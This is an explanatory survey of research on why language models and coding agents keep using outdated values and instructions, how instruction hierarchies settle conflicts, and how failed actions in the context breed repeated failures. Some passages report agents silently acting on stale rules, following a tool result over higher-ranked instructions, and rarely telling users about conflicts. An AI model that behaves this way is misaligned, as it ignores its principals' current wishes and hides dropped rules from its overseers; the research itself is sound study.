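The simplest test uses a list of lines that assign values to named variables. One variable is reassigned several times, and the model must give its current value. The researchers padded every prompt with unrelated lines to a total of 20, 40 or 80 lines, so they could compare prompts containing two, four or eight old values with equally long prompts containing none.

Without old values, the small open model Qwen2.5-7B was nearly perfect at every length. With two old values, it answered 82% of the questions correctly, and with eight, only 45%. When old values were present, accuracy also fell with length. With two old values, it dropped from 91% at 20 lines to 70% at 80 lines.

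Of Qwen's 333 wrong answers, 331 were old values of the variable it was asked about, and the other two came from elsewhere in the prompt. Qwen tended to return recent old values. When there were eight old values, 43.9% of the old-value errors gave the most recent one, compared with the 12.5% expected if the choice were random.

An earlier study, *Unable to Forget* (Wang and Sun, 2025), reported the same kind of decline in dozens of models. Wang and Sun updated 46 variables up to 400 times each, in mixed order, and asked for the last value of each one. Accuracy fell by about the same number of points each time the number of updates doubled. To rule out length as the cause, they kept the text the same size and varied how many variables the model had to report. Llama 4 Maverick got nearly 100% when it had to report two and under 5% when it had to report all 46. But the number of old values in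 the text didn't change either, so this drop could come from the longer answer. Guo and colleagues' control is more convincing because it keeps the question the same and removes only the old values.

The studies disagree about which old value models return by mistake. Many of the errors Wang and Sun recorded at high loads were among the first few values. In *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, Chattaraj and Raj (2026) also found that early values intruded, and in all 39 models they tested, earlier values disrupted recall of later ones more than the reverse. More than 97% of the wrong answers gave users no sign of uncertainty.

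The format of a test can hide these errors. *Do LLMs Forget What They Should?* (Qian, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduced ICF-Bench, a set of 2,000 dialogues, and found that models with good memory were not necessarily good at disregarding outdated information. When Guo and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-7B on ICF-Bench's questions about changed preferences, accuracy was about 70% whether the model wrote its own answer or picked from a list. But old preferences made up 82.1% of the wrong written answers, compared with 29.4% of the wrong choices from a list. Stale binding is also not the usual way models lose track of things. On two older benchmarks that involve following objects or people through a story, only 1.4% and 25.9% of errors matched an earlier state.

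### Larger and newer models

Larger models can handle more updates before they fail. With 64 old values in 320 lines, GPT-4o missed 7 of 50 questions and Qwen2.5-72B missed 11, and every wrong answer was an old value. With 256 old values, GPT-4o gave an old one on 32 of 36 questions, even when it could reason briefly first. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered all 36 correctly. Users don't correct an agent 256 times on one point, so current models should rarely fail to follow a plainly stated replacement.

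Guo and colleagues did find a task that frontier models often fail. They wrote logs of 2,048 operations on 16 slots, each holding a numbered parcel or software build. Each operation cycles the contents of two, three or four slots, but some operations don't count because they were aborted or happened in a test environment. The model has to say what one slot holds at the end. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 correctly and Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18. Both got all 40 right when given a snapshot of the final state.

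The snapshots are far shorter than the logs and require no calculation, so this gap doesn't measure interference from old values. Length alone is unlikely to explain the gap. Sol had failed on four pilot logs, but it answered every question correctly once the researchers marked all the operations as cancelled, which left the text just as long. It also succeeded when they inserted an accurate record of the state before the last 512 operations.

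Thirteen of Opus's 22 failures named an item that had been in the slot earlier, and the other nine hit the output limit before reaching an answer. The thirteen are weak evidence of stale bindings, because nearly all of the 16 items would have passed through that slot after circulating through 16 slots for so long, so almost any wrong answer would name an earlier occupant. In one failure, Opus correctly traced the item backwards through 210 moves and then misread a single cycle, a calculation error that has little in common with reverting to JSON.

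### Attention drift

To find out why models use old values instead of current ones, Guo and colleagues built a benchmark called Controlled In-Context Memory (CICM). Its core is 1,200 dialogues in which a user states and then changes preferences about music, meals and ways of learning. A program sets every value and its position, so the researchers know where the old and current values are. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell from 47.1% with one old value to 31.7% with six.

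Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B still held information about the current value when they answered with an old one, so these errors don't seem to come from losing it. The researchers tested this with a probe, a simple classifier trained to read the current value from the model's internal state at the point where it answers. On old-value errors, the probe assigned the current value an average probability of 84.8% for Qwen and 82.2% for Llama, while probes trained on shuffled labels scored 3.2% to 6.4%. The probe's scores were about seven points lower on these errors than on correct answers, however, and a probe can't show whether the model used the information.

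The researchers then measured where the attention went. If A_old is the total attention weight on the old values and A_current the weight on the current one, then:

old-value share = A_old / (A_old + A_current)

A share of 0.6 means that 60% of the attention given to the variable's values went to outdated ones. Guo and colleagues call it attention drift when more of a model's attention goes to old values than to the current one. In Qwen2.5-7B, the share was 19.4 percentage points higher when the model wrongly answered with an old value than when it answered correctly, after adjusting for prompt length. In Llama-3.1-8B, the difference was 1.2 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. In five models, including these two, a conflicting update shifted attention towards the old value compared with an equally long dialogue without a conflict. This also happened when the models answered correctly,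 so some drift is evidently harmless.

Dialogues with more old values tend to produce both more attention to old values and more errors, so the gap in Qwen does not establish a cause. To test for one, the researchers took 120 overwrite prompts that Qwen2.5-7B had failed and made a second version of each, renaming the variable in the earlier lines so that nothing competed with the current value. Qwen answered the second versions correctly. The researchers then copied one component at a time from the successful run into the failed one and measured how much of the lost preference for the current value each component restored.

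Copying the internal state in late layers restored 78.1% of what was lost, while copying it in early and middle layers restored nothing. Copying the old values' keys (the lists of numbers that the attention calculation compares with the current position) restored 49.2%. Copying the current value's own key made matters worse by 21.3%. The error seems to arise late in the computation, from how well the old values match the question rather than from a faulty record of the new value.

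The researchers found a similar result in Pythia-160M, a model small enough for them to test every head separately. Removing the heads that promoted old values corrected 38.4% of old-value errors, compared with 8.7% for randomly chosen heads. In another test on this model, the researchers replaced the update's key with one from a successful run. This fixed 93% of errors when the question came straight after the update, but only 9% when the rest of the conversation, including another mention of the old value, came in between. If larger models behave the same way, an agent could follow a correction at first and later return to the old instruction. The researchers couldn't check this because the larger models made too few errors in this test.

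### How several old values outweigh one current value

Guo and colleagues explain the effect with a simplified model that has a single layer and copies each value with a probability equal to its attention weight. Suppose the current value has score s and each of k old values scores 1 lower. Counting only these positions, the current value's weight is:

exp(s) / (exp(s) + k × exp(s − 1)) = 1 / (1 + k/e)

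where e is about 2.718. With one old value the weight is 0.73, with three it is 0.48, and with eight it is 0.25. The current value's score never changes. It also remains the largest single weight throughout, since with three old values each of those gets only 0.17.

In the benchmark, the old values all differ, so their share of the probability is split among several wrong answers. Old instructions may interfere more in a coding session, where the request for JSON, the JSON exporter and the test written for it all support the same wrong answer, so their weights would add up.

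The design of these models doesn't guarantee that newer text gets a higher attention score than older text. Many of them encode position by rotating the lists of numbers that attention compares, each by an angle that depends on its place in the text. As a result, the score for otherwise identical text rises and falls in waves as the distance grows. Guo and colleagues give an example with a single wave that repeats every ten positions. When the current value is one position back and the old value is five back, the odds favour the current value by about 6 to 1. When both are five positions further back, the same odds favour the old value. Real attention heads combine many waves, and training can make a model favour recent text, so the example shows only that this preference has to be learned.

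### Mentioning the old value again

In half of the CICM dialogues, the user mentions an old value again shortly before the question, saying they are "still thinking about" it when comparing options. Qwen2.5-7B gave an old value in 84.8% of these dialogues and in 14.5% of the rest. The competition formula may explain this difference, since each mention adds another position that matches the question and carries the wrong answer. But the remark is ambiguous, and a human reader might take it as a change of mind.

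Guo and colleagues therefore rewrote the remark to say that the value was an earlier choice and "no longer current". Qwen's rate of old-value answers dropped to 25.5%. The rate was 17.0% with neutral text in place of the remark, so most of the original effect came from the wording. To test the effect of position, they moved the reworded remark within otherwise identical dialogues. Qwen gave old values in 14.8% of cases when the remark was 20 to 32 messages before the question, and in 36.7% when it was two to eight messages before. GPT-4o gave none in either arrangement.

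This matters for corrections like "not JSON, CSV", which repeat the old value just before the agent acts. For a small model like Qwen2.5-7B, leaving out the word "JSON" may be safer. For stronger models, the evidence slightly favors including it. GPT-4o gave old values in 19.0% of dialogues with the ambiguous remark, in 2.8% with neutral text, and in none when the user said outright that the value was obsolete. Nobody tested this exact wording, and it puts the current value last, which may help. An agent could read "Use CSV" on its own as a request for a second format alongside JSON. "The export format is now CSV with semicolons, replacing the earlier one" avoids both problems.

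Telling a model to disregard old values does not work reliably. When the question included a note that later mentions of earlier choices were not updates, GPT-4o's accuracy on the dialogues with the ambiguous remark rose from 79.7% to 88.7%, but Qwen's fell from 12.3% to 7.3%. Wang and Sun inserted an instruction to forget all previous updates to a variable. At 100 updates, this raised accuracy by less than ten points, and errors then clustered on the values just before the instruction.

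Wang and Sun got better results by inserting a fake exchange: a question about the current values, made-up answers from the assistant, and a new request introducing the remaining updates. With this break in the text, Gemini 2.0 Flash did as well after 150 updates as it otherwise did after 30 to 45. But the break makes the model discount everything before it, which would include any instructions that still apply. These experiments ended in May 2025, and the results may not hold for newer models.

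### Redirecting attention

If misdirected attention causes the errors, redirecting it should fix them. Guo and colleagues added a number β to the attention scores of the current value in selected heads and subtracted β from those of the old values. This multiplies the ratio of the current value's weight to each old value's weight by exp(2β). In the example with eight old values, a β of 1 would raise the current value's weight from 0.25 to 0.72. They adjusted β to each input for five models and used a fixed setting for two. They compared this repair with a plain reminder, which restates the current value in a message inserted before the question. The table gives accuracy on 960 CICM dialogues not used to tune the method.

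| Model | Setting of β | Unaided | Attention redirected | Reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Adjusted | 16.5% | 95.2% | 99.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Adjusted | 27.7% | 93.1% | 68.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Adjusted | 41.7% | 88.6% | 65.4% |
| Mistral-7B | Adjusted | 5.4% | 81.4% | 98.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Adjusted | 47.1% | 91.9% | 82.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Fixed | 37.6% | 68.9% | 88.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Fixed | 40.5% | 41.7% | 98.5% |

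The adjusted version also preserved at least 98% of the answers that were already right. Shifting attention to random positions barely helped, and shifting it towards the old values lowered accuracy. This is good evidence that attention affects the answer in these models.

The method is much less useful as a remedy. A program first has to identify the current value by recognising the benchmark's fixed phrases, and it could then answer the question itself. The method also requires labelled examples and access to the model's internals, so someone using Claude Code or Codex can't apply it. Anyone can send a reminder, and reminders did better than the method in four of the seven models, but with reminders the two Llama models still got about a third of the answers wrong. A reminder also leaves the old values in the context, whereas replacing an old requirement in a written specification removes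 it from that document.

### From stored values to instructions about work

Looking up a value is easier than following an instruction, because the question names the variable and the model answers only once. An agent told to leave existing tests alone has to remember this at every relevant step without being reminded. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) also points out that after a correction, the plan, the choice of files and the half-written code still reflect the earlier reading of the task. Similarly, a web agent can leave an old starting point in a form it has already filled in. Even if the agent attended to the newest instruction, it would still have to change the form or the code.

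Guo and colleagues came closest to testing this with 24 planning tasks, such as booking a venue and a caterer. Requirements changed repeatedly over 24 or 96 directives, some of which withdrew earlier ones, and the model had to choose the best action under the rules still in force. GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Sonnet 5 each chose that action on 88 to 95 of 96 prompts. The remaining responses were cut off, lost to a provider error or in an unusable format, so no readable response chose the wrong action. This is the best evidence that strong reasoning models can keep track of revised instructions, at least when every rule is explicit and the model makes one decision at the end.

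Tests on coding are less reassuring, although they measure different things. *From Tools to Teammates* (2025) scattered simple coding rules, some later updated, through a series of conversations between a model and a mentor. Even small models could apply a single rule in isolation, but only larger ones still did well when a full conversation contained several rules and irrelevant talk. *MTAC-IFBench* (2026) tested coding agents over several turns and compared how well they followed new constraints and updates to existing ones. It suggests interference from the replaced constraints as a likely reason for the difference, but did not look inside the models to confirm this.

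Outdated text can misdirect a coding agent when nothing contradicts it. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026) tested three cases in which a project's instruction file contained an outdated line. Agents running on Claude Haiku and Claude Sonnet acted on the line in two of them. The line affected the agents only when the task led them to what the line described. In the third case, the agents found the right file within two tool calls and never tried the outdated location.

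*Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) gives some reasons why agents trust outdated lines in instruction files. "Use print() for progress messages" may have begun as a description of the code, but it still reads as a command after the code changes. Claude Code also tells the model to follow the file exactly as written, which gives the line more authority. A mid-task correction differs because the context also contains a newer instruction.

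The influence of an old instruction is hard to see from outside. In the 133 runs where agents acted on the outdated line, they mentioned the instruction file beforehand in only two. This supports the suspicion that old instructions cause trouble more often than coding logs show. Some of this influence is hard to detect even in a controlled test. *When Instructions Change* (2026) measures how often replaced instructions affect later answers, but it counts only instructions that ask for something visible. It is easy to notice when an agent still replies in Chinese after the user has switched to English, but an agent that still avoids editing a test after the user has lifted the ban may look as if it had no reason to edit it.

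## What agents do when instructions conflict or pile up

Tests of stale values usually have a clear right answer because the user has explicitly replaced one value with another. Two instructions can also conflict when the user has withdrawn neither, and instructions that don't conflict can pile up until the agent misses some. The CSV session can illustrate all three situations.

"Use JSON instead" explicitly replaces the format in the first request, and "Go back to CSV, but with semicolons" then replaces the JSON instruction. The agent should follow the newest instruction about format.

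With one more assumption, two instructions that are still in force would conflict. Suppose the project's instruction file tells the agent to stop only when every test passes. If the user's rule against touching existing tests also protects the JSON test, removing the JSON exporter would leave a failing test that the agent isn't allowed to change. The agent has to break a rule, keep the unwanted exporter, or ask the user.

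Suppose the file also sets a maximum line length, requires a description of every function, fixes the date format and forbids new software libraries. The agent can follow all of these rules and still use semicolons, but each added rule is one more it can miss.

### The intended order of priority

A model that follows instructions well can still pick the wrong one when two conflict. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) treats following instructions and choosing between them as separate questions. It calls a ranking of instructions by source an "instruction hierarchy", which is meant to settle which instruction the model should follow when they conflict.

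OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, ranks system messages from OpenAI above instructions from an application's developer, and the developer's instructions above the user's. No message can override the root rules at the top of the ranking. Default guidelines rank lowest, and even a hint in the conversation can override them. Tool outputs and the model's own earlier messages have no authority unless a higher-ranking instruction grants it. If an error message in the CSV session contains a suggestion to edit a test, the agent should treat the suggestion as information, unless the user has told it to follow suggestions in error messages.

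When two instructions have equal rank, the one in the later message supersedes the earlier one if it contradicts it, overrides it or makes it irrelevant. When the model can't tell whether the user has changed the subject, it should lean towards treating the earlier context as still relevant. These rules settle most of the CSV session. The request for semicolons supersedes the request for JSON, while the rule about tests still applies because no later instruction changes it.

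But the rule that a later message supersedes an earlier one doesn't cover two contradictory lines in the same message. In that case, the model has to rely on what the writer probably meant.

Ranking instructions by source can also make a user's correction fail by design. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) describe a developer who sets up a bot to answer every message with a single haiku. If a user asks for three haiku to choose from, the bot should still write only one. OpenAI notes that users may be unaware of any developer messages, so they could easily think the agent is ignoring them.

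OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026, updating the chain of command and adding a section on how to infer people's intentions from context (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found the hierarchy "fundamentally unchanged", so the 2025 rules remain a reasonable guide. The new version includes more guidance on following the spirit of an instruction as well as its letter, and on asking when a request is unclear. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's reliance on rules with Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which emphasises character.

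### Which instruction models follow

OpenAI's newer models follow the Spec more often than GPT-4o did. Guo and Wolfe tested the models on 596 short conversations, with GPT-5 Thinking as the grader. GPT-4o complied in 72% of cases, GPT-5 Thinking in 89% and GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%. The newer models also followed the chain of command better. However, the overall scores also cover other behavior, such as honesty and style, and the test did not include agents.

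Automatic graders can also get priorities wrong. *IF-RewardBench* (2026) found that when a system prompt and a user prompt conflict, models acting as judges tend to prefer the response that follows the user. Most of these judges did significantly worse than random guessing on examples drawn largely from such conflicts. Guo and Wolfe gave their grader the Spec and a short rubric for each conversation, and they checked the rubrics against human judgements. Both steps should reduce the problem.

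Scores depend heavily on the number of ranks. GPT-5.4 scores above 99% on conventional tests with two ranks, according to *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026). On a test with many ranks, it scored 39.5%, and the best of ten models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 42.7%. A user's corrections all have the same rank, so the low scores are more relevant to agents that take instructions from many tools and subagents.

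Most such tests can't show why a model chose one source over another, because a system prompt differs from a user's message in position, role and often a label such as "operator policy". In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) therefore kept the wording of each instruction fixed and varied only how it reached the model. Their 1,080 scenarios each contain up to five incompatible instructions, and a program checks which one the model followed.

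In one scenario, the operator, the project configuration, the user, a tool result and a saved note each specify a different style of capitals and separators for field names. Qwen3-8B followed the tool result, which has no authority of its own under OpenAI's ranking. The researchers tested 14 open-weight models in 26 configurations, running all but two both with and without step-by-step reasoning. Their percentages exclude replies that followed none of the instructions.

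Models followed the first of two conflicting lines in 72% to 95% of replies when both lines were in the same message, and in 23% to 63% when they were in separate messages. This matters for instruction files, which a harness may deliver as a single block. If someone adds a new rule at the bottom without deleting the old one above it, the new rule probably won't prevail. Within the system message, models followed the second of two conflicting lines in only 11% to 36% of replies.

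Across messages, the model families behaved differently:

| Measure | Qwen 3 | Qwen 3.5 | gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the later of two conflicting lines from the user, a tool result or a saved note | 69–89% | 60–81% | 51–58% |
| Followed the operator's line when it came first and a later line contradicted it | 6–17% | 12–42% | 63–76% |

The Qwen models mostly followed the later instruction, even when the operator's earlier one should have outranked it. This helps a user who corrects an agent, but it also lets a tool result override a standing rule. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to rank instructions by source, and its results fit that training. However, the training may not explain the difference, because the gpt-oss family has only two models and its message format also differs from Qwen's. Order still mattered for gpt-oss, which followed the operator's instruction in about 88% of replies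 when it came last. The models followed user instructions less reliably when tool results conflicted with them. In those cases, gpt-oss-120b followed the user 69% of the time, and Qwen3-14B without reasoning did so only 53% of the time.

Putting a policy in the system message didn't ensure that agents followed it. In tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, every configuration followed an operator's policy less often when it came first in the real system message than when the same labelled text came first in a user message. The difference ranged from 6 to 49 percentage points. The system role itself may not be the cause, because the message formats also put the tool descriptions in the system message, next to the policy. The drop disappeared in formatting tasks, which had no such tools.

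Qwen 3 followed the later of two contradictory lines 17 to 29 points more often when at least one came after the task description than when both came before it. Laddha and colleagues suggest that a line placed after the task may read as a correction to it. This result is encouraging for real mid-task corrections, which always come after the task. Words like "instead" also make their purpose clearer than that of the bare contradictions in this test.

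Models rarely told the user about a conflict. A keyword search found a warning or hedge in at most 2.9% of the replies that followed one of two conflicting instructions, though it could have missed unusual wording. Under OpenAI's rules, a model can drop an instruction without comment if the user has replaced it, but should tell the user if it can't carry out an instruction that still applies. In the conflict over the JSON test, the user would presumably want to know which rule the agent had broken.

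Reasoning helped when the priorities were explicit. Laddha and colleagues gave each instruction a number and told the models to follow the one with the lowest number. Qwen3.5-122B, the largest Qwen model, followed this rule in 76% of its choices with reasoning off and 95% with it on. Those figures exclude replies that acted on neither instruction. When the researchers counted such replies as failures, they could rule out 95% reliability for each of the 26 configurations, even with only two priority levels.

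These tests used open-weight models and short, mostly one-line instructions. The best commercial models may well do better, as GPT-5.4's score with two ranks suggests.

### How many rules a model can follow at once

Suppose a model follows each of n rules with probability p, and following one rule makes it neither more nor less likely to follow another. The probability that it follows all of them is then:

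P(all n rules) = p^n

A model that follows each rule with probability 0.98, independently of the others, has about an 82% chance of following all of ten rules and a 55% chance of following all of thirty. To follow all thirty 95% of the time, it would need to follow each one with probability of about 0.998. The same calculation applies to one rule over many steps. An agent that leaves the existing tests alone with probability 0.999 at each step has about a 90% chance of doing so for 100 steps in a row.

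Real rules differ in difficulty, so their number alone says little. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) measured how often GPT-4o followed six rules for writing code when given one rule at a time:

| Rule | Followed on its own |
|---|---|
| Licence notice | 100% |
| Indentation | 100% |
| Description of each function | 100% |
| Form of comparisons | 99.2% |
| Maximum line length | 86.8% |
| Length of variable names | 79.4% |

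Multiplying these rates gives a 68% chance of following all six rules. The last two rules alone give 69%, so the other four lower the chance by only about one percentage point. Someone with a long list of rules would gain more by using an automatic formatter for line length than by deleting the licence rule.

The multiplication assumes that mistakes are independent, but they can coincide. For example, an agent that never opens the instruction file will miss every rule in it. Coinciding mistakes raise the chance of a perfect result because they leave more replies with no mistakes. If p stays at 0.98 for each of ten rules, the chance of following all ten ranges from 80%, when no reply breaks more than one rule, to 98%, when every reply that breaks one rule breaks all ten. The formula's 82% is close to the minimum, so a model that does much worse must be following the individual rules less often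 when they are given together.

IFScale, a 2025 test by Jaroslawicz and colleagues, gives some evidence that this happens. In the test, 20 models from seven providers had to include between 10 and 500 specified keywords in a text. According to *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026), the strongest models performed steadily at first, then declined more sharply beyond a certain number of rules. A constant probability p of following each rule can't produce that pattern, because p^n falls fastest at the beginning. This suggests that the best models have spare capacity up to a point and start missing rules beyond it.

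Rules that look compatible may also conflict, as when a prompt asks for a brief answer and for an explanation of every step. Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025), in *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*, tested prompts with up to ten instructions and found that tension between instructions was an important reason models followed a smaller share of them as more were added. Their remedy was to repair the response after the model had written it. This raised the share of instructions followed by up to 7 percentage points when the prompt had two instructions, but by at most 4 when it had ten.

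The number of instructions may hardly matter when there are only a few. Laddha and colleagues found no consistent effect across model families for prompts with 2 to 12 instructions, though they used only ten sets of instructions. In *AGENTIF* (2025), a test built around the instructions that agents receive, scores generally fell as instructions got longer or contained more constraints, and models rarely followed the longest ones perfectly. *AGENTIF* recommends splitting a task into parts with shorter instructions. Longer instructions tend to contain more constraints, so these results don't show whether length or the number of constraints lowers scores.

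A user who corrects an agent four times adds perhaps four or five rules. IFScale's larger prompts contain hundreds, so the corrections alone are unlikely to exceed a current model's capacity. But the agent may already have a long list of rules from its system prompt and instruction files, and a correction can conflict with any of them.

### Fewer rules for newer models

Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (July 2026) describes transcripts from the company's own use of Claude Code in which a single request contained several conflicting messages, such as "leave documentation as appropriate" and "DO NOT add comments". The messages came from the system prompt, the user and skills, which are files of instructions that Claude loads when they seem relevant. Claude could generally work out what the user wanted, but had to think more carefully before deciding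 what to do. Anthropic doesn't say how common these conflicts were or how much extra reasoning they took.

This may help explain why inconsistent instructions almost never appeared as a cause of complaints in public session logs, which don't always include an agent's instruction files. Some of the explicit constraints that agents broke in those sessions may have conflicted with a rule the researchers couldn't see.

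Anthropic responded by removing more than 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for models such as Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, and reports no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. The old prompt told Claude to write no comments by default and never to write long ones. The new one tells it to match the surrounding code's comment density, naming and style. A user's request for detailed comments would have contradicted the old rule, but it only makes the new one more specific.

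The unchanged scores show that the models didn't need most of the deleted text for those tasks, but not that deleting it made the agent better. If the evaluations contained few requests that clashed with the old rules, they would have missed much of the benefit. The advice is also specific to newer models. Anthropic says older models would often have gotten the comments wrong without the strict rules, so it accepted that the rules would sometimes be wrong.

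Anthropic gives similar advice for CLAUDE.md, the project instruction file that Claude Code reads at the start of every session. It recommends describing the project briefly and using most of the file for pitfalls that Claude couldn't discover from the code. Specialised instructions, such as how to verify a certain kind of change, can go in separate files that Claude loads when it needs them. Anthropic also removed instructions that appeared in two places. Earlier Claude models sometimes needed the repetition, or were more likely to follow instructions near the end of the context.

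According to Anthropic's user guide, if Claude keeps breaking a rule in CLAUDE.md, the file is probably too long and the rule is getting lost. The guide suggests pruning the file or adding emphasis such as "IMPORTANT". For anything that must happen every time, it recommends a hook, which is a script that the harness runs automatically at a set point. In the CSV project, a hook could block all edits to the folder of existing tests, regardless of how many other rules were in the context. The user would still have to decide whether the JSON test belongs in that folder.

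## How failed attempts left in the context lead to more failures

When an agent's action fails, the action and its error message stay in the context. Sessions with many errors often end badly, but hard tasks could cause both the errors and the bad ending. *The Cost of Failure* (Wang, An and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of past errors from that of task difficulty by changing an agent's history while keeping its task the same. The agent, Qwen3-8B, played ALFWorld, a text game about household chores such as heating an egg and putting it on a table.

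They first measured how much of each game's history consisted of failures:

error token density = tokens in failed actions and their error messages / all tokens in the history

Qwen completed 40.1% of games with an error-text density of zero, between 11.7% and 16.7% of those with a density above zero but below 40%, and 6.7% of those with a density of 40% or more. This association doesn't show that error text caused the failures, because an agent stuck on a hard game keeps adding error text until it runs out of moves.

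To test causation, the researchers stopped games a quarter or half of the way through and continued each one from the same game state, with the same number of moves left. Before continuing, they added either one to three failed actions with their error messages to the history, or the same number of neutral turns of matching length. The table shows how the success rate changed, in percentage points, compared with continuing from the original history.

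| Added to the history | Added a quarter of the way through | Added halfway through |
|---|---|---|
| One failed turn | −4.7 | −4.3 |
| One neutral turn | −0.9 | −2.3 |
| Two failed turns | −5.7 | −6.0 |
| Two neutral turns | −3.8 | −3.0 |
| Three failed turns | −8.2 | −8.8 |
| Three neutral turns | −5.6 | −5.9 |

With three turns, about two thirds of the loss comes from the added turns, whatever they contain. The failures themselves cause a further drop of 1.9 to 3.8 points, which doesn't clearly grow with the number of failures. Three repeats of the quarter-way test gave similar results, but they used the same games, so they don't show how much the effect would vary on other games.

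Success rose by 2.0 to 2.5 points when the researchers deleted the latest failed turn from the context, and by 13.6 to 20.0 points when they deleted the latest two. The larger gain is a poor estimate of the harm done by two failures, because only games with at least two failures qualified for that test, and in many of them the agent may already have been stuck in a loop. Deletion also shortens the history, which helps by itself.

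The insertion test is the best evidence that failed attempts do harm beyond taking up space in the context, but the measured harm was a few points, for one small model playing one game. All the failures were actions that the game rejected, and no person corrected the agent.

### Training agents to fail less often

Wang and colleagues also trained models to make fewer failed tool calls. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task several times, and training makes the better attempts more likely. If only the final result counts, two successful attempts rank equally even when one is full of failed calls. The researchers therefore scored each attempt separately on the share of its tool calls that ran, and combined this with the score for success.

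Qwen3-8B succeeded in 31.2% of ALFWorld games after ordinary training and 41.2% after the new training, while its error token density fell from 8.7% to 2.8%. Across six combinations of model and task, accuracy rose by 3.3 to 10.0 points, with the largest gains where error token density fell most.

That pattern fits the idea that error text does harm, but a simpler explanation is that an agent that wastes fewer moves has more left for useful ones. On competition mathematics problems, Qwen3-8B gained 3.3 points while its density fell only from 0.8% to 0.6%, which seems too small a change to explain the gain. A variant that added the validity score directly to the success reward also weakens the link between density and success. It raised the smaller Qwen3-4B's density in ALFWorld from 23.7% to 36.1%, yet the model's success rate still rose from 17.8% to 20.9%.

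### Repeating the failed action

Agents sometimes resend a failed command unchanged. One possible explanation is that the model didn't understand the error message. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, tested this explanation on six very small models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The models used simulated office tools, such as a calendar and a contact list, and three of them also repaired short programs.

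Gumaan measured the probability that a model assigned to a particular faulty call before and after the call and its error message were added to the context. The call became more probable in all six models and in at least 90% of individual cases, by a factor of about 2.8 per token, whereas a useful error message should make it less probable. When the models chose among four specific calls, their average probability of choosing the failed one rose from 6% to 54%.

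With greedy decoding, in which a model always writes the most probable next token, the models repeated the failed call exactly in 19% of cases on average, compared with none before the failure. The rate was 27% to 43% for the three SmolLM2 models and at most 3% for the other three.

To find out what caused the increase, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral reply, "Call recorded." The change in the logarithm of the call's probability then splits into two parts:

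total change = change from adding the call with a neutral reply + change from replacing that reply with the error message

For the largest model on the office tasks, 11.67 of the total 13.91 came from the failed call and 2.24 from the error message. Overall, the wording of the failed call accounted for 83% of the effect. The error message made repetition slightly more likely with the office tools and slightly less likely in program repair. The models therefore did respond to the message somewhat in program repair, but the tendency to copy the failed call was much stronger.

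Induction heads are a plausible mechanism. These attention heads find an earlier passage that matches the current text and promote whatever came next in that passage. Once the model has written the start of a call, they would make it more likely to complete the call as before. Gumaan did not examine the models' attention, so this remains a hypothesis.

Further tests on two of the smallest models support the focus on wording. Neither a hint in the error message about the correct argument nor an instruction not to repeat failed calls made a measurable difference. A second failure of the same call made another repeat much more likely. When Gumaan replaced the call with a short description of what had gone wrong, most of the effect disappeared. A note saying only that attempt 1 had failed worked at least as well, so the benefit came from removing the call, not from the description.

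### Less repetition without more success

Gumaan then let one of the models, Qwen2.5-0.5B, attempt 24 office tasks on its own with greedy decoding, and varied how the harness handled failed calls.

| Treatment of failed calls | Tasks solved | Failed calls that exactly repeated an earlier one | Runs that ended in a loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the call and error | 42% | 31% | 29% |
| Keep both and tell the model not to repeat failed calls | 58% | 24% | 17% |
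| Replace the call and error with a description | 33% | 16% | 8% |
| Delete the call and error | 33% | 80% | 67% |
| Keep both but block exact repeats | 42% | 8% | 12% |
| Use a description and block exact repeats | 33% | 7% | 4% |

Deleting the failure produced by far the most repetition. Greedy decoding is deterministic, so a model given the same text writes the same call again. If the model chose its tokens partly at random, as many deployed models do, a second attempt could differ.

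This does not necessarily contradict the deletion result in ALFWorld, because one test measured repetition and the other measured success. The ALFWorld agent may also have taken other steps after the deleted failure, in which case it would not have returned to exactly the same text. The safest conclusion is that deleting a failure helps only if something else about the next attempt changes, such as the instructions, the files or the random choices.

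The methods that reduced repetition the most did not increase the number of solved tasks. In one run with blocking, the agent reused its faulty call and added pieces of the error message as an extra argument. Many failures were unrelated to repetition, since 18% of the model's actions were ordinary prose where the harness required a tool call.

The instruction not to repeat failed calls had the opposite result, raising the share of solved tasks by 17 points with no clear effect on repetition. With so few tasks, the true gain could be anywhere from 4 to 33 points. Gumaan offers no firm explanation. The copying effect was weaker in the larger models within each family, and the study didn't test any model large enough to show whether it persists in current coding agents.

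### Copying replies that did not fail

Agents also imitate earlier actions that worked. In *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026) measured Qwen3-8B's attention in eight environments, including mazes, web shopping and ALFWorld. As the history grew, a larger share of attention went to the agent's own earlier replies, while the share going to user inputs, which contained the environment's responses, stayed about the same.

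Much of that attention followed a diagonal pattern. The tenth token of a new reply, for example, attended mostly to tokens around the tenth position in earlier replies. Wan and colleagues use the term "conversational inertia" for the resulting tendency to imitate earlier replies. Copying would produce this pattern, but agents also write every reply in the same format, so some of it may be harmless. The researchers did not test whether changing the attention directly would change the agents' behavior.

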